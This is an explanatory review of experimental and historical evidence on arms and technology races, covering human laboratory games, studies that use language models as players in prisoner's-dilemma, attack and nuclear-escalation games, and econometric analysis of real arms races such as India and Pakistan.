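The flat response between 60% and 90% does not prove that people in races ignore danger, because each participant played only one race, and newcomers to plain dilemmas also barely respond to the horizon.

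### Copying, or habit?

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The researchers conclude that Unsafe play can spread through reciprocal or defensive responses.

Single-round payoffs can't explain such copying, because the gain from Unsafe is the same whichever move the rival made. Replying to Unsafe with Unsafe is also a weak punishment, since it takes only 0.4 points from the rival. Any advantage in copying must therefore come through the prize.

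Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this analysis was exploratory and does not show that one move causes the next, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race. The regressions also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

The registered analysis gives a different result. It uses a mixed model that gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play Unsafe and then estimates the additional effect of the last round. Its estimates imply the following for a participant with an average attitude to risk, in a typical pair that is level in the race.

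| Previous round | Chance of playing Unsafe next |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 62% |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | 69% |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | 47% |
| Both Unsafe | 61% |

Among people who had just played Safe, the rival's last move made a difference of only about seven points, narrowly missing statistical significance. Participants' own last move mattered more. Those who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival were less likely to play Unsafe again. The paper's supplement presents this as agreeing with the main analysis, but in that analysis the rival's last move was the strongest predictor and the participant's own last move had no reliable effect.

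The two analyses give different results on whether mutual Unsafe play sustains itself. In the exploratory regression with interactions, the odds of playing Unsafe are about 2.4 times as high after mutual Unsafe play as after mutual restraint. In the mixed model, the odds are nearly the same after either outcome, and lasting differences between pairs account for the persistence. After mutual Unsafe play, the chance of another Unsafe move is about 78% in a pair one standard deviation more Unsafe than the typical pair, and about 41% in a pair one standard deviation less Unsafe.

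Some of those differences may come from copying. Randomly matched strangers have no reason to resemble each other, so partners who end up alike have probably influenced each other. A separate baseline for each pair can hide that influence, but the baseline also reflects the habits both players brought with them. An experiment could separate copying from habit by having a computer rival play Unsafe in randomly chosen rounds.

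According to the mixed model's figures, two players who had both just chosen Safe would both choose it again only about 14% of the time if they chose independently. In the pairs that Vespa and colleagues studied, each player chose Safe again 98% of the time after both had chosen it.

### Ahead and behind

The paper's title attributes Unsafe development to falling behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than for copying, because the estimated effect of position depends on how the regression is specified. If the regression includes the last moves but assumes that a lead has the same effect after all of them, players who are ahead are slightly, but not significantly, more likely to play Unsafe. If the effect of a lead can vary with the last moves, being ahead reduces Unsafe play after a round in which both players chose Safe. This reduction is significant only when the regression also includes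 the player's first move, and then barely (p = 0.048). Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, a lead is associated with more Unsafe play.

A player's position is hard to separate from their habits. Their lead is half a step for every extra Unsafe move they have made, so someone who habitually plays Unsafe will usually be ahead.

The rules also give a trailing player a reason other than fear to play Unsafe, because only winners can suffer a setback. A player who is sure to lose can therefore collect an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. For a player who is sure to win a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90%, one more Unsafe round adds ten percentage points to the chance of losing about 110 points, an expected loss of roughly 11. Even players who calculated calmly would therefore seem to become reckless when they fell behind. This incentive would be weaker in a race where a trailing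 player could also suffer a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. Every race had two players, two moves and the same stopping rule, so the experiment cannot show how a longer horizon, a third company or a milder form of Unsafe would affect play. It also had no condition with the same risks but no rival, so it is uncertain how much of the Unsafe play, if any, was due to competition.

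### Four rules for the same race

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth rule, unsafe-first copying, to the three in Han and colleagues' earlier race model. They then let a population of players copy whichever rules did well.

If players can use only the two unconditional rules, Always Safe and Always Unsafe, two Always Safe players each expect a payoff of 59. Two Always Unsafe players each expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. When an Always Unsafe player meets an Always Safe player, the Unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − p) and the Safe player gets 5.4.

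| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Below a maximum risk of 51.5%, mutual Unsafe play is the only equilibrium of this smaller game. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual Unsafe and mutual Safe play are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 92.1%, only mutual Safe play is. Safe becomes risk-dominant at about 66%, so risk dominance would favour Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%, but the participants' behaviour did not change between those two levels.

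The copying rules change the result. The next table gives the row player's expected payoff, rounded to whole points, at a maximum risk of 90%.

| Player's rule | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against tit-for-tat | Against unsafe-first copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 | 59 | 9 |
| Always Unsafe | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 59 | 17 | 59 | 22 |
| Unsafe-first copying | 97 | 7 | 47 | 7 |

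Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against an Always Safe player, an unsafe-first copier plays Unsafe in the first round, gains half a step, and then copies the opponent's Safe moves until the end. That half-step lead wins the whole prize, and one Unsafe round carries an average risk of only about 12%, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

The same opening works less well against tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat player answers with Unsafe in round 2, just as the copier returns to Safe, which levels the race. They keep swapping moves, so the copier plays Unsafe about half the time and wins if the number of rounds is odd and ties if it is even. At 90% the risk is not worth taking, because the copier expects 47 instead of 59. At 60% it expects about 62, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium there.

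When the maximum risk is 90%, tit-for-tat also does better than the alternatives against an Always Unsafe rival, because it loses the race. It falls half a step behind in round 1, then plays Unsafe for the rest of the race and never catches up. It earns 2 points in each later round and never faces a setback, because it never wins the prize. It earns 17 points in total, compared with 7 for playing Unsafe from the start. Losing becomes the better choice once the maximum risk exceeds about 76%. In most repeated games, tit-for-tat protects restraint by punishing a breach, but here it succeeds partly by letting the rival win a dangerous prize.

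At 60%, unsafe-first copying and Always Unsafe are the equilibrium rules, but only by a small margin. In a population of unsafe-first copiers, a tit-for-tat player would earn about half a point less than the others.

Even at 90%, Always Safe can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players, as in the plain prisoner's dilemma. Once Always Safe makes up about a quarter of the population, a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies its opponent does better than both. The model also leaves out strategies that speed up late in the race.

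### A fit with almost no selection

When payoffs strongly influence copying, the model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at low and intermediate risk and almost never once tit-for-tat takes over, but the participants behaved very differently.

The model fits the data best with a selection strength β of 0.01 and a 5% chance that a player adopts a random rule. At that β, a player who meets someone earning 12 more points has a 53% chance of copying them, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence. A 50-point gap raises the chance only to 62%.

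If payoffs had no influence, the four rules would be equally common on average and players would choose Unsafe half the time, whatever the risk. The observed rates, 56% to 64%, are not far above half. The good fit shows that players leaned slightly towards the choice the payoffs favoured, with a great deal of noise. It is poor evidence that people used these four rules, since many other models of noisy players with a mild preference for Unsafe would fit three treatment averages about as well. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the rules after seeing the data. Their prediction of more Unsafe play at 10% does support the model, because they made it before testing that group.

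### Rockets and first strikes

In an arms race, the danger usually comes from the rival's weapons. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) had 228 students at Monash University in Australia play in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for A$1. Players could not sell or scrap rockets, so stocks never shrank.

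In any round, a player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings, received only a tenth of later ones, and could not strike back. If the attacker had fewer rockets, the strike destroyed only the attacker. If both players had the same number, it destroyed them both, as in mutually assured destruction.

Backward induction predicts peace in this game if players care only about money. A strike costs money and brings none, so no such player would strike in round 13, the last round. Nobody would then need a rocket in round 12, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A known last round undermines restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it should prevent the arms race altogether.

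Abbink and colleagues ran four versions of their experiment. In the basic one, both players started with no rockets and could see each other's stock. The second version hid the rival's stock. In the third, one player started half a rocket ahead, so the stocks could never be equal. The fourth kept this head start and let the players split A$7 in every round if they agreed on how to divide it.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average rockets bought | Average in pairs without a strike |
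|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stocks | 29 | 45% | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| Hidden stocks | 29 | 10% | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Head start | 30 | 70% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Head start with trade | 26 | 27% | 3.3 | 3.6 |

When players could see each other's rocket stocks, both players in 12 of the 29 pairs bought a rocket every round. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the gap opened. No pair stayed unarmed. Matching each other's purchases prevented strikes but cost each player A$12, compared with average earnings of A$31.50 for the whole session.

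Most buyers in the visible and hidden versions said afterwards that they wanted insurance against attack, and fewer than 5% said they meant to strike. Abbink and colleagues cite a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which a small chance that the rival is determined to arm leads both sides to arm. In the result by Kreps and colleagues, by contrast, a small chance of meeting a reciprocator sustains restraint.

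Hiding the stocks cut the number of strikes but not the amount of arming. Sixteen pairs had unequal stocks at some point, and none of them fought, since neither player knew who was ahead. Secrecy may discourage attack but make an arms agreement harder to keep, because players can't respond to a breach they don't see.

When one player had a head start, players bought far fewer rockets, but in many pairs this was because a strike had already ended the contest. Nine of the players with the head start struck in the first round. Of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful, seven reached a gap of at least one and a half rockets. The weaker player cannot close a gap that large and overtake in a single round, so the stronger player can safely wait. Fifteen of the 21 strikes took place at a gap of half a rocket, where one purchase could put the weaker player ahead. However, the players' own choices produced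 these gaps, so the size of the gap may not be what kept the pairs peaceful.

Trade reduced strikes from 70% of pairs to 27%. With trade, a strike also destroyed the income from future deals. Partners nearly always agreed on a deal, usually an even split. Average arms purchases were slightly higher with trade, but the difference was not significant, so the data don't support Abbink and colleagues' conclusion that trade also reduced arms races. They tested trade only when one player had a head start, so its effect on two equal rivals is unknown.

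Players could not scrap rockets, so the experiment can't show whether rivals would de-escalate. Abbink and colleagues suggest adding that option. Researchers have long studied gradual disarmament in the laboratory. *Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964) proposed such a game as a research tool. Letting players move gradually would also allow a test of the theory of small breaches, which is impossible in games where the only choices are Safe and Unsafe.

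### Patent races

Economists have run experiments on races in which firms spend money on research to reach a discovery first. These experiments contain no accidents, so heavy spending is wasteful rather than dangerous, but they show whether rivals keep spending heavily once one of them is ahead.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) gave pairs of players a target level of knowledge and a prize for reaching it. In each round, a player chose no effort, low effort or high effort, and high effort cost more than three times as much as low. If both invested, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other's work. In the equilibrium they tested, tied players both choose high effort, but a player two or more points behind gives up and the leader then slows to low effort.

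Participants roughly followed this pattern. They put in the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when behind, and they wasted more in races that began level. A clear lead therefore tended to make the contest less intense, just as the head start reduced rocket purchases.

Giving up when behind in a patent race looks like the reverse of what Fernández Domingos and Han report, but the incentives differ. A follower in a patent race saves money by giving up. In their race, a follower who plays Safe earns less, because Unsafe pays more in every round and only the winner faces the risk. Whether followers become reckless or give up may depend on whether they have to pay for the extra speed.

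Earlier experiments give less consistent support to the idea that a lead ends the contest. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model in which chance affects how fast research advances. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, though this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race progressed.

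Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with no fixed end and a series of prizes. In theory, small changes in the payoffs determine whether both firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. Participants were much less sensitive to those changes, and in most treatments one firm tended to become an entrenched leader. Mutual build-up usually faded because one side had won a lasting advantage, not because the two had agreed to hold back. An equilibrium model that allows for noisy choices fitted the behaviour well.

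Kassab and Xie summarise a 2005 experimental study by Damiano Silipo in which rivals could do their research jointly or separately. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the end of the race.

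## Language models as players

An experiment with people needs dozens or hundreds of paid participants for each new condition, so researchers have tested only a few versions of a race. Some researchers now replace the people with language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. The researcher describes the game in the prompt, reads the model's choice from its reply, adds the result of the round to the prompt and asks for the next choice. Adding a player or announcing the last round takes little more than a new sentence in the prompt. But rewording the prompt can also change the model's choices, even when the game stays the same.

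### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models a choice between attacking and doing nothing. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The paper gives no version numbers for the last two. Chupilkin ranked the four outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but assigned them no points. A game lasted up to ten periods, and any attack ended it immediately.

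In the basic version, two copies of a model played without knowing how many periods there would be. Each of the other versions changed one thing, either adding a third copy, announcing that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the copies send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in an attack.

| Model | Two agents, unknown end | Three agents | Known ten-period end | Messages |
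|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Each percentage in a model's row is based on 20 games, so one game changes it by five percentage points, and GPT-5's small changes mean very little. GPT-5 Mini's 75% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The gap between Sonnet and the other three models is far too large to be chance.

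The average rose with three agents partly because there was one more possible attacker. If each agent had attacked independently and as readily as in the pairs, the average would have risen from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining increase comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars to six wars in 20 games.

The game has a serious limit as a test of whether reciprocal risk-taking lasts. An attack ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate and the two players can't return to restraint. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before any agent had seen its rival act. The experiment measures whether a model will strike first or expects to be struck, but it can't measure what happens after a breach.

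Messages also had an odd effect. With messaging, first-period wars fell from 51 to 33 in 80 games, even though each agent sent its message together with its move and the other agent could read it only in the next period. Promises from the rival can't have caused that drop, because nobody had received one yet. Perhaps knowing that a channel existed, or having to write a message, was enough. In Vespa and colleagues' groups, by contrast, people exchanged messages before the match began.

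With a known end, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period, and in some of their written explanations the models reasoned backwards from period ten to period one. That argument fits the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma better than this game, because an Unsafe move in round 9 of the dilemma leaves round 10 to be played, while an attack in period 9 here cancels period 10. If payoffs add up over the periods, two agents who wait in period 9 and both attack in period 10 get R + P each, while an agent who attacks a peaceful rival in period 9 gets only T. With the running payoffs, attacking is better (5 against 4). If P were 2.5, waiting would be better (5.5 against 5), even though the outcomes would be ranked the same. Chupilkin's prompt included only the ranking, not whether payoffs accumulate. The models may have reproduced a textbook proof without checking whether it applied.

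### How models respond to a breach

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) directly studied retaliation and recovery. They used the running example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and called the two moves L and R to keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" out of the prompt. In their main test, they asked each model for its opening move and its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. The table gives the share of Safe replies for four of the models.

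| Previous round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Safe, rival Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Model Unsafe, rival Safe | 100% | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Both Unsafe | 100% | 42% | 0% | 56% |

GPT-5, the fifth model, behaved much like Claude Sonnet 4, except that it returned to Safe only 54% of the time after exploiting a Safe rival.

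GPT-4o followed grim trigger. After a round in which both players had chosen Unsafe, the other models were far more likely to switch to Safe than the people in Vespa and colleagues' pairs, who did so only 3% of the time. But when only the other player had chosen Unsafe, four of the five models always responded with Unsafe, while about a third of the people in that position chose Safe again. The comparison is rough because the people were playing real matches for money, while the models were answering one question about a hypothetical previous round.

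Based on these replies, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would escape mutual Unsafe play in a single round, but after a one-sided breach they would fall into the same alternation as two tit-for-tat players. Against a rival that always played Unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as easy to exploit as win-stay lose-shift, because it too would play Safe every other round.

Pal and colleagues then told the models that the match would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same replies at every value. Llama 3.3 switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of stopping, whether that chance was 1% or 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the expected match got shorter. People in their first match also barely respond to its expected length, and these models had no earlier matches to learn from.

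### Three outcomes from one deadline

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play full matches against one another and told them that there would be exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 played Unsafe only in the last round, and the other four models played Safe in every round. Chupilkin's games between copies of GPT-5 also had an announced length of ten rounds, and all 20 ended in war.

The two experiments differ in at least four ways. Pal and colleagues gave points, used neutral letters for the moves, let the match continue after an Unsafe move and asked for an answer without reasons. Chupilkin gave a ranking, called the unsafe move ATTACK, ended the game after it and asked for reasons. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it's impossible to tell which of them explains why restraint lasted nine rounds in one experiment and was absent in the other.

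Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found both patterns and a third in one set of games. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with an announced end. GPT-5 Nano chose Safe less than 3% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro chose it 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 chose it at least 99% of the time at the start and about 57% of the time in the last round. According to Affonso, people usually choose it 10% to 20% of the time in a last round.

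Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. But a simpler explanation fits equally well, since a player that ignored the end of the game until the last round would also switch to Unsafe in that round.

### Models in the AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* brings models closest to the subject of races. Its researchers, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, gave seven models the task that those two had given to people, with the same payoffs, prize, hidden end and levels of risk. Each model ran 30 races against a copy of itself. For five of the models the paper breaks down Unsafe play by the maximum risk of a setback:

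| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which played Unsafe in 33% and 22% of the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

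Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its average of 33% implies that it also rarely played Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60%. This pattern is close to the best that two copies of the same player can do with unconditional rules. Two Always Unsafe players have a slightly higher expected payoff than two Always Safe players at a maximum risk of 10%, but less than half their payoff at 60%. People's Unsafe play did not drop this sharply as the risk rose.

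The paper's title refers to a comparison of whole sequences of moves, which sorted the first five rounds of 760 players, human and machine, into 11 groups with similar moves and positions. People appeared in all 11 groups, but every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two groups that opened with mutual Safe play, and 95% of GPT-5 nano's players fell into three. The models' narrower range is a warning for anyone who wants to replace human participants with a model. It is also partly a result of the comparison's design, because the human sample was 340 different people and each model's sample was one model asked 60 times.

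The evidence on whether players reciprocate a rival's risky choices is thin. Researchers trained a statistical program to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight, though the program predicted human moves only somewhat better than guessing. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, 4% for GPT-5 nano and 43% for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure reflects two copies of the model moving alike because they were reacting to the same level of risk, rather than copying each other. Races between copies of the same model are therefore a poor way to detect reciprocity.

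### Three to five companies

The same researchers ran races among three, four and five copies of GPT-5 nano and of GPT-5.4 nano, 180 races in all.

| Companies in the race | Unsafe moves, GPT-5.4 nano | Unsafe moves, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 21.9% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the group grew. The rates for GPT-5.4 nano hardly differ across group sizes, and each figure is based on only 30 races. Its rate of 84% in groups of three is not directly comparable to its rate of about 55% in pairs because, according to the paper, the multiplayer races have no matching two-player condition.

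Adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the prompt longer. The companies divide a market income of 4, and each Safe company pays 1 for precautions, so when all are Safe, each earns 0.33 a round with three companies, nothing with four and −0.20 with five. In a five-company race, an agent that always plays Safe loses money every round, even if all the others play Safe too. A change in behaviour between three and five companies could come from the group size, the payoffs or the prompt length, so the table can't be used to test the theory that larger groups find restraint harder.

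### A ladder with thirty rungs

Two-move games leave out small violations, gradual build-up and partial retreat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave players 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games with 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention.

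No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models did sometimes move down to a less violent option. After an action at the nuclear level, which includes alerts and threats, the opponent de-escalated in 25% of 268 cases. Opponents in these games mostly answered harsh threats with equally harsh or harsher actions, although in theory such threats can make restraint possible.

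The setting contributed to this behavior. Every game ended with a winner, so a concession brought a leader closer to defeat, and mutual restraint earned no reward comparable to R in a prisoner's dilemma. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one, and at least one scenario included a warning to a rising power that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the incentives alone might explain the behavior.

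GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125, the use of tactical weapons at 450, and 1,000 is all-out war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median was about 850 in both conditions. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, such as one involving a threat to the regime's survival, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Payne argues that the deadline is the more likely cause because the models behaved consistently across scenarios.

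The simulation also had a small probability of accidentally replacing a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew when this happened. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less aggressive choice. But Payne ran no games without accidents, and none of these five studies varied how often mistakes occur, so they don't test the theory that forgiving rules do better than tit-for-tat when players make mistakes.

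### What the prompt contributes

GPT-5 nano was the least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, cooperating 1.5% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In the AI race it was the most careful of the seven models, playing Safe 83% of the time. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a race can end in a setback, but GPT-5 nano was just as careful when the maximum risk was 10%, where Always Unsafe earns more than Always Safe whether the opponent always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. The model may have been responding to the labels in the race. The moves there were called Safe and Unsafe, and developers train their models to avoid unsafe conduct, whereas Affonso used letters such as J and F.

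A test in *Humans Are More Diverse* supports the suspicion, though on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model played by the same rules under eight different stories, with the letters P and Q replacing the names of the moves. Six of the stories led to different play from the plain version when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. The paper treats this result as diagnostic only, because the model had failed a test of whether it understood the game.

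The failures in their main audit of that model are instructive:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff of one round | 100% |
| Working out who has won and what they receive | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A player who knows the rules perfectly but can't say who is ahead may still make moves that look like a strategy, so an experimenter has to check whether a model is keeping track. The paper reports no such check for the seven models in its human comparison. The audit covered only this one small model, and Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models may well not lose track in the same way.

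Short instructions about character have even larger effects. Seven models were given such instructions at six levels, and describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised their Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, attitude to risk had made little difference. Pal and colleagues found that the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" alone moved Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to almost constant Unsafe play. Game theory assumes that every player has this aim, so the restraint these models show without the sentence is weak evidence about whether restraint earns more points.

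### Familiar games and short-lived models

Language models' training data also includes writing about these games. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear throughout the literature, and some of Chupilkin's models described their choice as "risk-dominant" or subgame-perfect. When a model attacks because the game has a known end, the result may show only that the theory was in its training data. People who have never heard of backward induction provide a more independent test of the theory.

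Chupilkin treats the models' written reasons as a record of what they considered before choosing, but warns that the reasons are generated text and not a direct view of a mind. His prompt listed the action first and the reasoning last, so some of the text may justify a move already made. Long peaceful games also produce many more entries than games that go to war in the first period, which inflates the share of cooperative reasons in his count.

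Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates when the model and prompt stay the same. In Chupilkin's games, the four models' baseline frequency of war ranged from 0% to 95%, but a third agent and a known end each raised it for all four, and messages raised it for none. Results like these can suggest which conditions are worth testing on people. They would be stronger evidence if they held across several prompt wordings, different names for the moves, and opponents other than the same model.

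Even a careful study's results may not hold for long, because developers replace their models within months. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash models from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. Size matters as well as age, since the larger GPT-5.4 had a cooperation rate of 48%.

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the summer of 2026. By then, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 all had successors. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a newer generation than any of their models named here.

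## Records of real arms and technology races

Governments in an arms race have far more at stake than participants in a laboratory experiment, but each race happens only once and nobody knows the payoffs. Researchers trying to tell whether two rivals respond to each other often have little more than both countries' yearly military budgets. Rising budgets can look much the same whether the two countries are reacting to each other, the same shock has hit both (such as a nearby war or a jump in oil revenue), or generals and arms makers in each country are pressing for money regardless of what the other country does.

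### Reaction equations

The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist whose best-known book on arms races appeared in 1960, after his death. He assumed that two countries adjust their military spending, m₁ and m₂, every year:

change in m₁ = a₁ + b₁m₂ − c₁m₁

change in m₂ = a₂ + b₂m₁ − c₂m₂

The budgets on the right-hand side are last year's. Each b measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival, and each c measures how much its own spending burdens it. Each a is the amount the country would add regardless of its rival's budget, out of ambition or an old grievance.

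Suppose both countries have a = 10 and c = 0.5. If neither reacts to the other (b = 0), each settles at a budget of 20. If b is 0.3, each settles at 50, so reciprocity can hold two countries at a high level of arms for decades without any further rise. If b is 0.6, both budgets grow without limit.

Governments in these equations don't look ahead, so they can't make threats or hold back this year in the hope of a reward next year. Even a precise estimate of b would therefore not show that a country was playing tit-for-tat.

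Precise estimates are also hard to get. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000) survey the difficulties in *The econometrics of arms races*, including expectations and trends. A government that expects its rival to buy bombers next year may raise its own budget first, and a regression on last year's figures will then make the rival appear to be the one responding. Two budgets that both grow over time will also correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Researchers can test whether the two series return to a stable relationship after drifting apart, but a shared cause could also produce that pattern.

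These complaints date back to at least 1976, when Rattinger concluded in *Econometrics and Arms Races* that new statistical methods had mostly changed how researchers estimated parameters.

### India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey

Decades of work on Richardson's equations have produced few clear cases of countries arming in response to each other. Even for the United States and the Soviet Union, the results are ambiguous and depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the model. India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs with consistent evidence of such a reaction. Studies of Greece and Turkey have reached conflicting conclusions.

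Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, use India and Pakistan to illustrate the Richardson model, and Greece and Turkey to illustrate a Markov switching model, which is closer to a repeated game. This kind of model treats each country as in either a high-spending or a low-spending state each year and estimates the probability of moving between them. In principle, it can be used to estimate how a country responds to each of the four possible combinations of the two countries' spending states in the previous year.

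In practice, the records are too short to show which rule each country follows. Suppose two countries have 40 years of budgets and both spent heavily in 30 of them. That leaves only ten years to estimate how each responds to the other three outcomes. The years after a one-sided breach are the most useful for telling one rule from another, but there may be only two or three of them.

Dunne and Smith conclude that the strength of reactions is unlikely to stay constant over time, which the empirical literature largely confirms, so an estimate from one period may be a poor guide to the next. They also conclude that two-country models leave out the wider strategic setting. For example, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that India is increasingly developing weapons that can reach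 targets throughout China, although it also continues to plan for its rivalry with Pakistan. A regression of Indian spending on Pakistani spending alone would attribute some of the spending aimed at China to Pakistan or leave it unexplained.

Averages over many countries avoid some of these problems. Dunne and Smith think such estimates may help to calculate what one country's military spending costs others. But an average reaction across a hundred countries doesn't show whether one country in a particular pair would stop arming if the other did.

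Budget data can also fail to show the most important moves in an arms race. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own on 28 and 30 May. This is a very clear example of one state answering another's risky choice with its own, but it would barely show up in annual spending totals.

### How races ended without war

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compare three strategies a state can use to reduce competition. It can act unilaterally, bargain tacitly by making a reduction and watching for a response, or negotiate. They ask how well each strategy works under different preferences and kinds of uncertainty, using examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war. These cases are useful for studying how cooperation happens, but they can't show how often the strategies fail.

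In nuclear testing, restraint broke down, the rival retaliated, and restraint partly returned, all in less than two years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained, and in August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests there, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers carried out more tests under it than they had before it.

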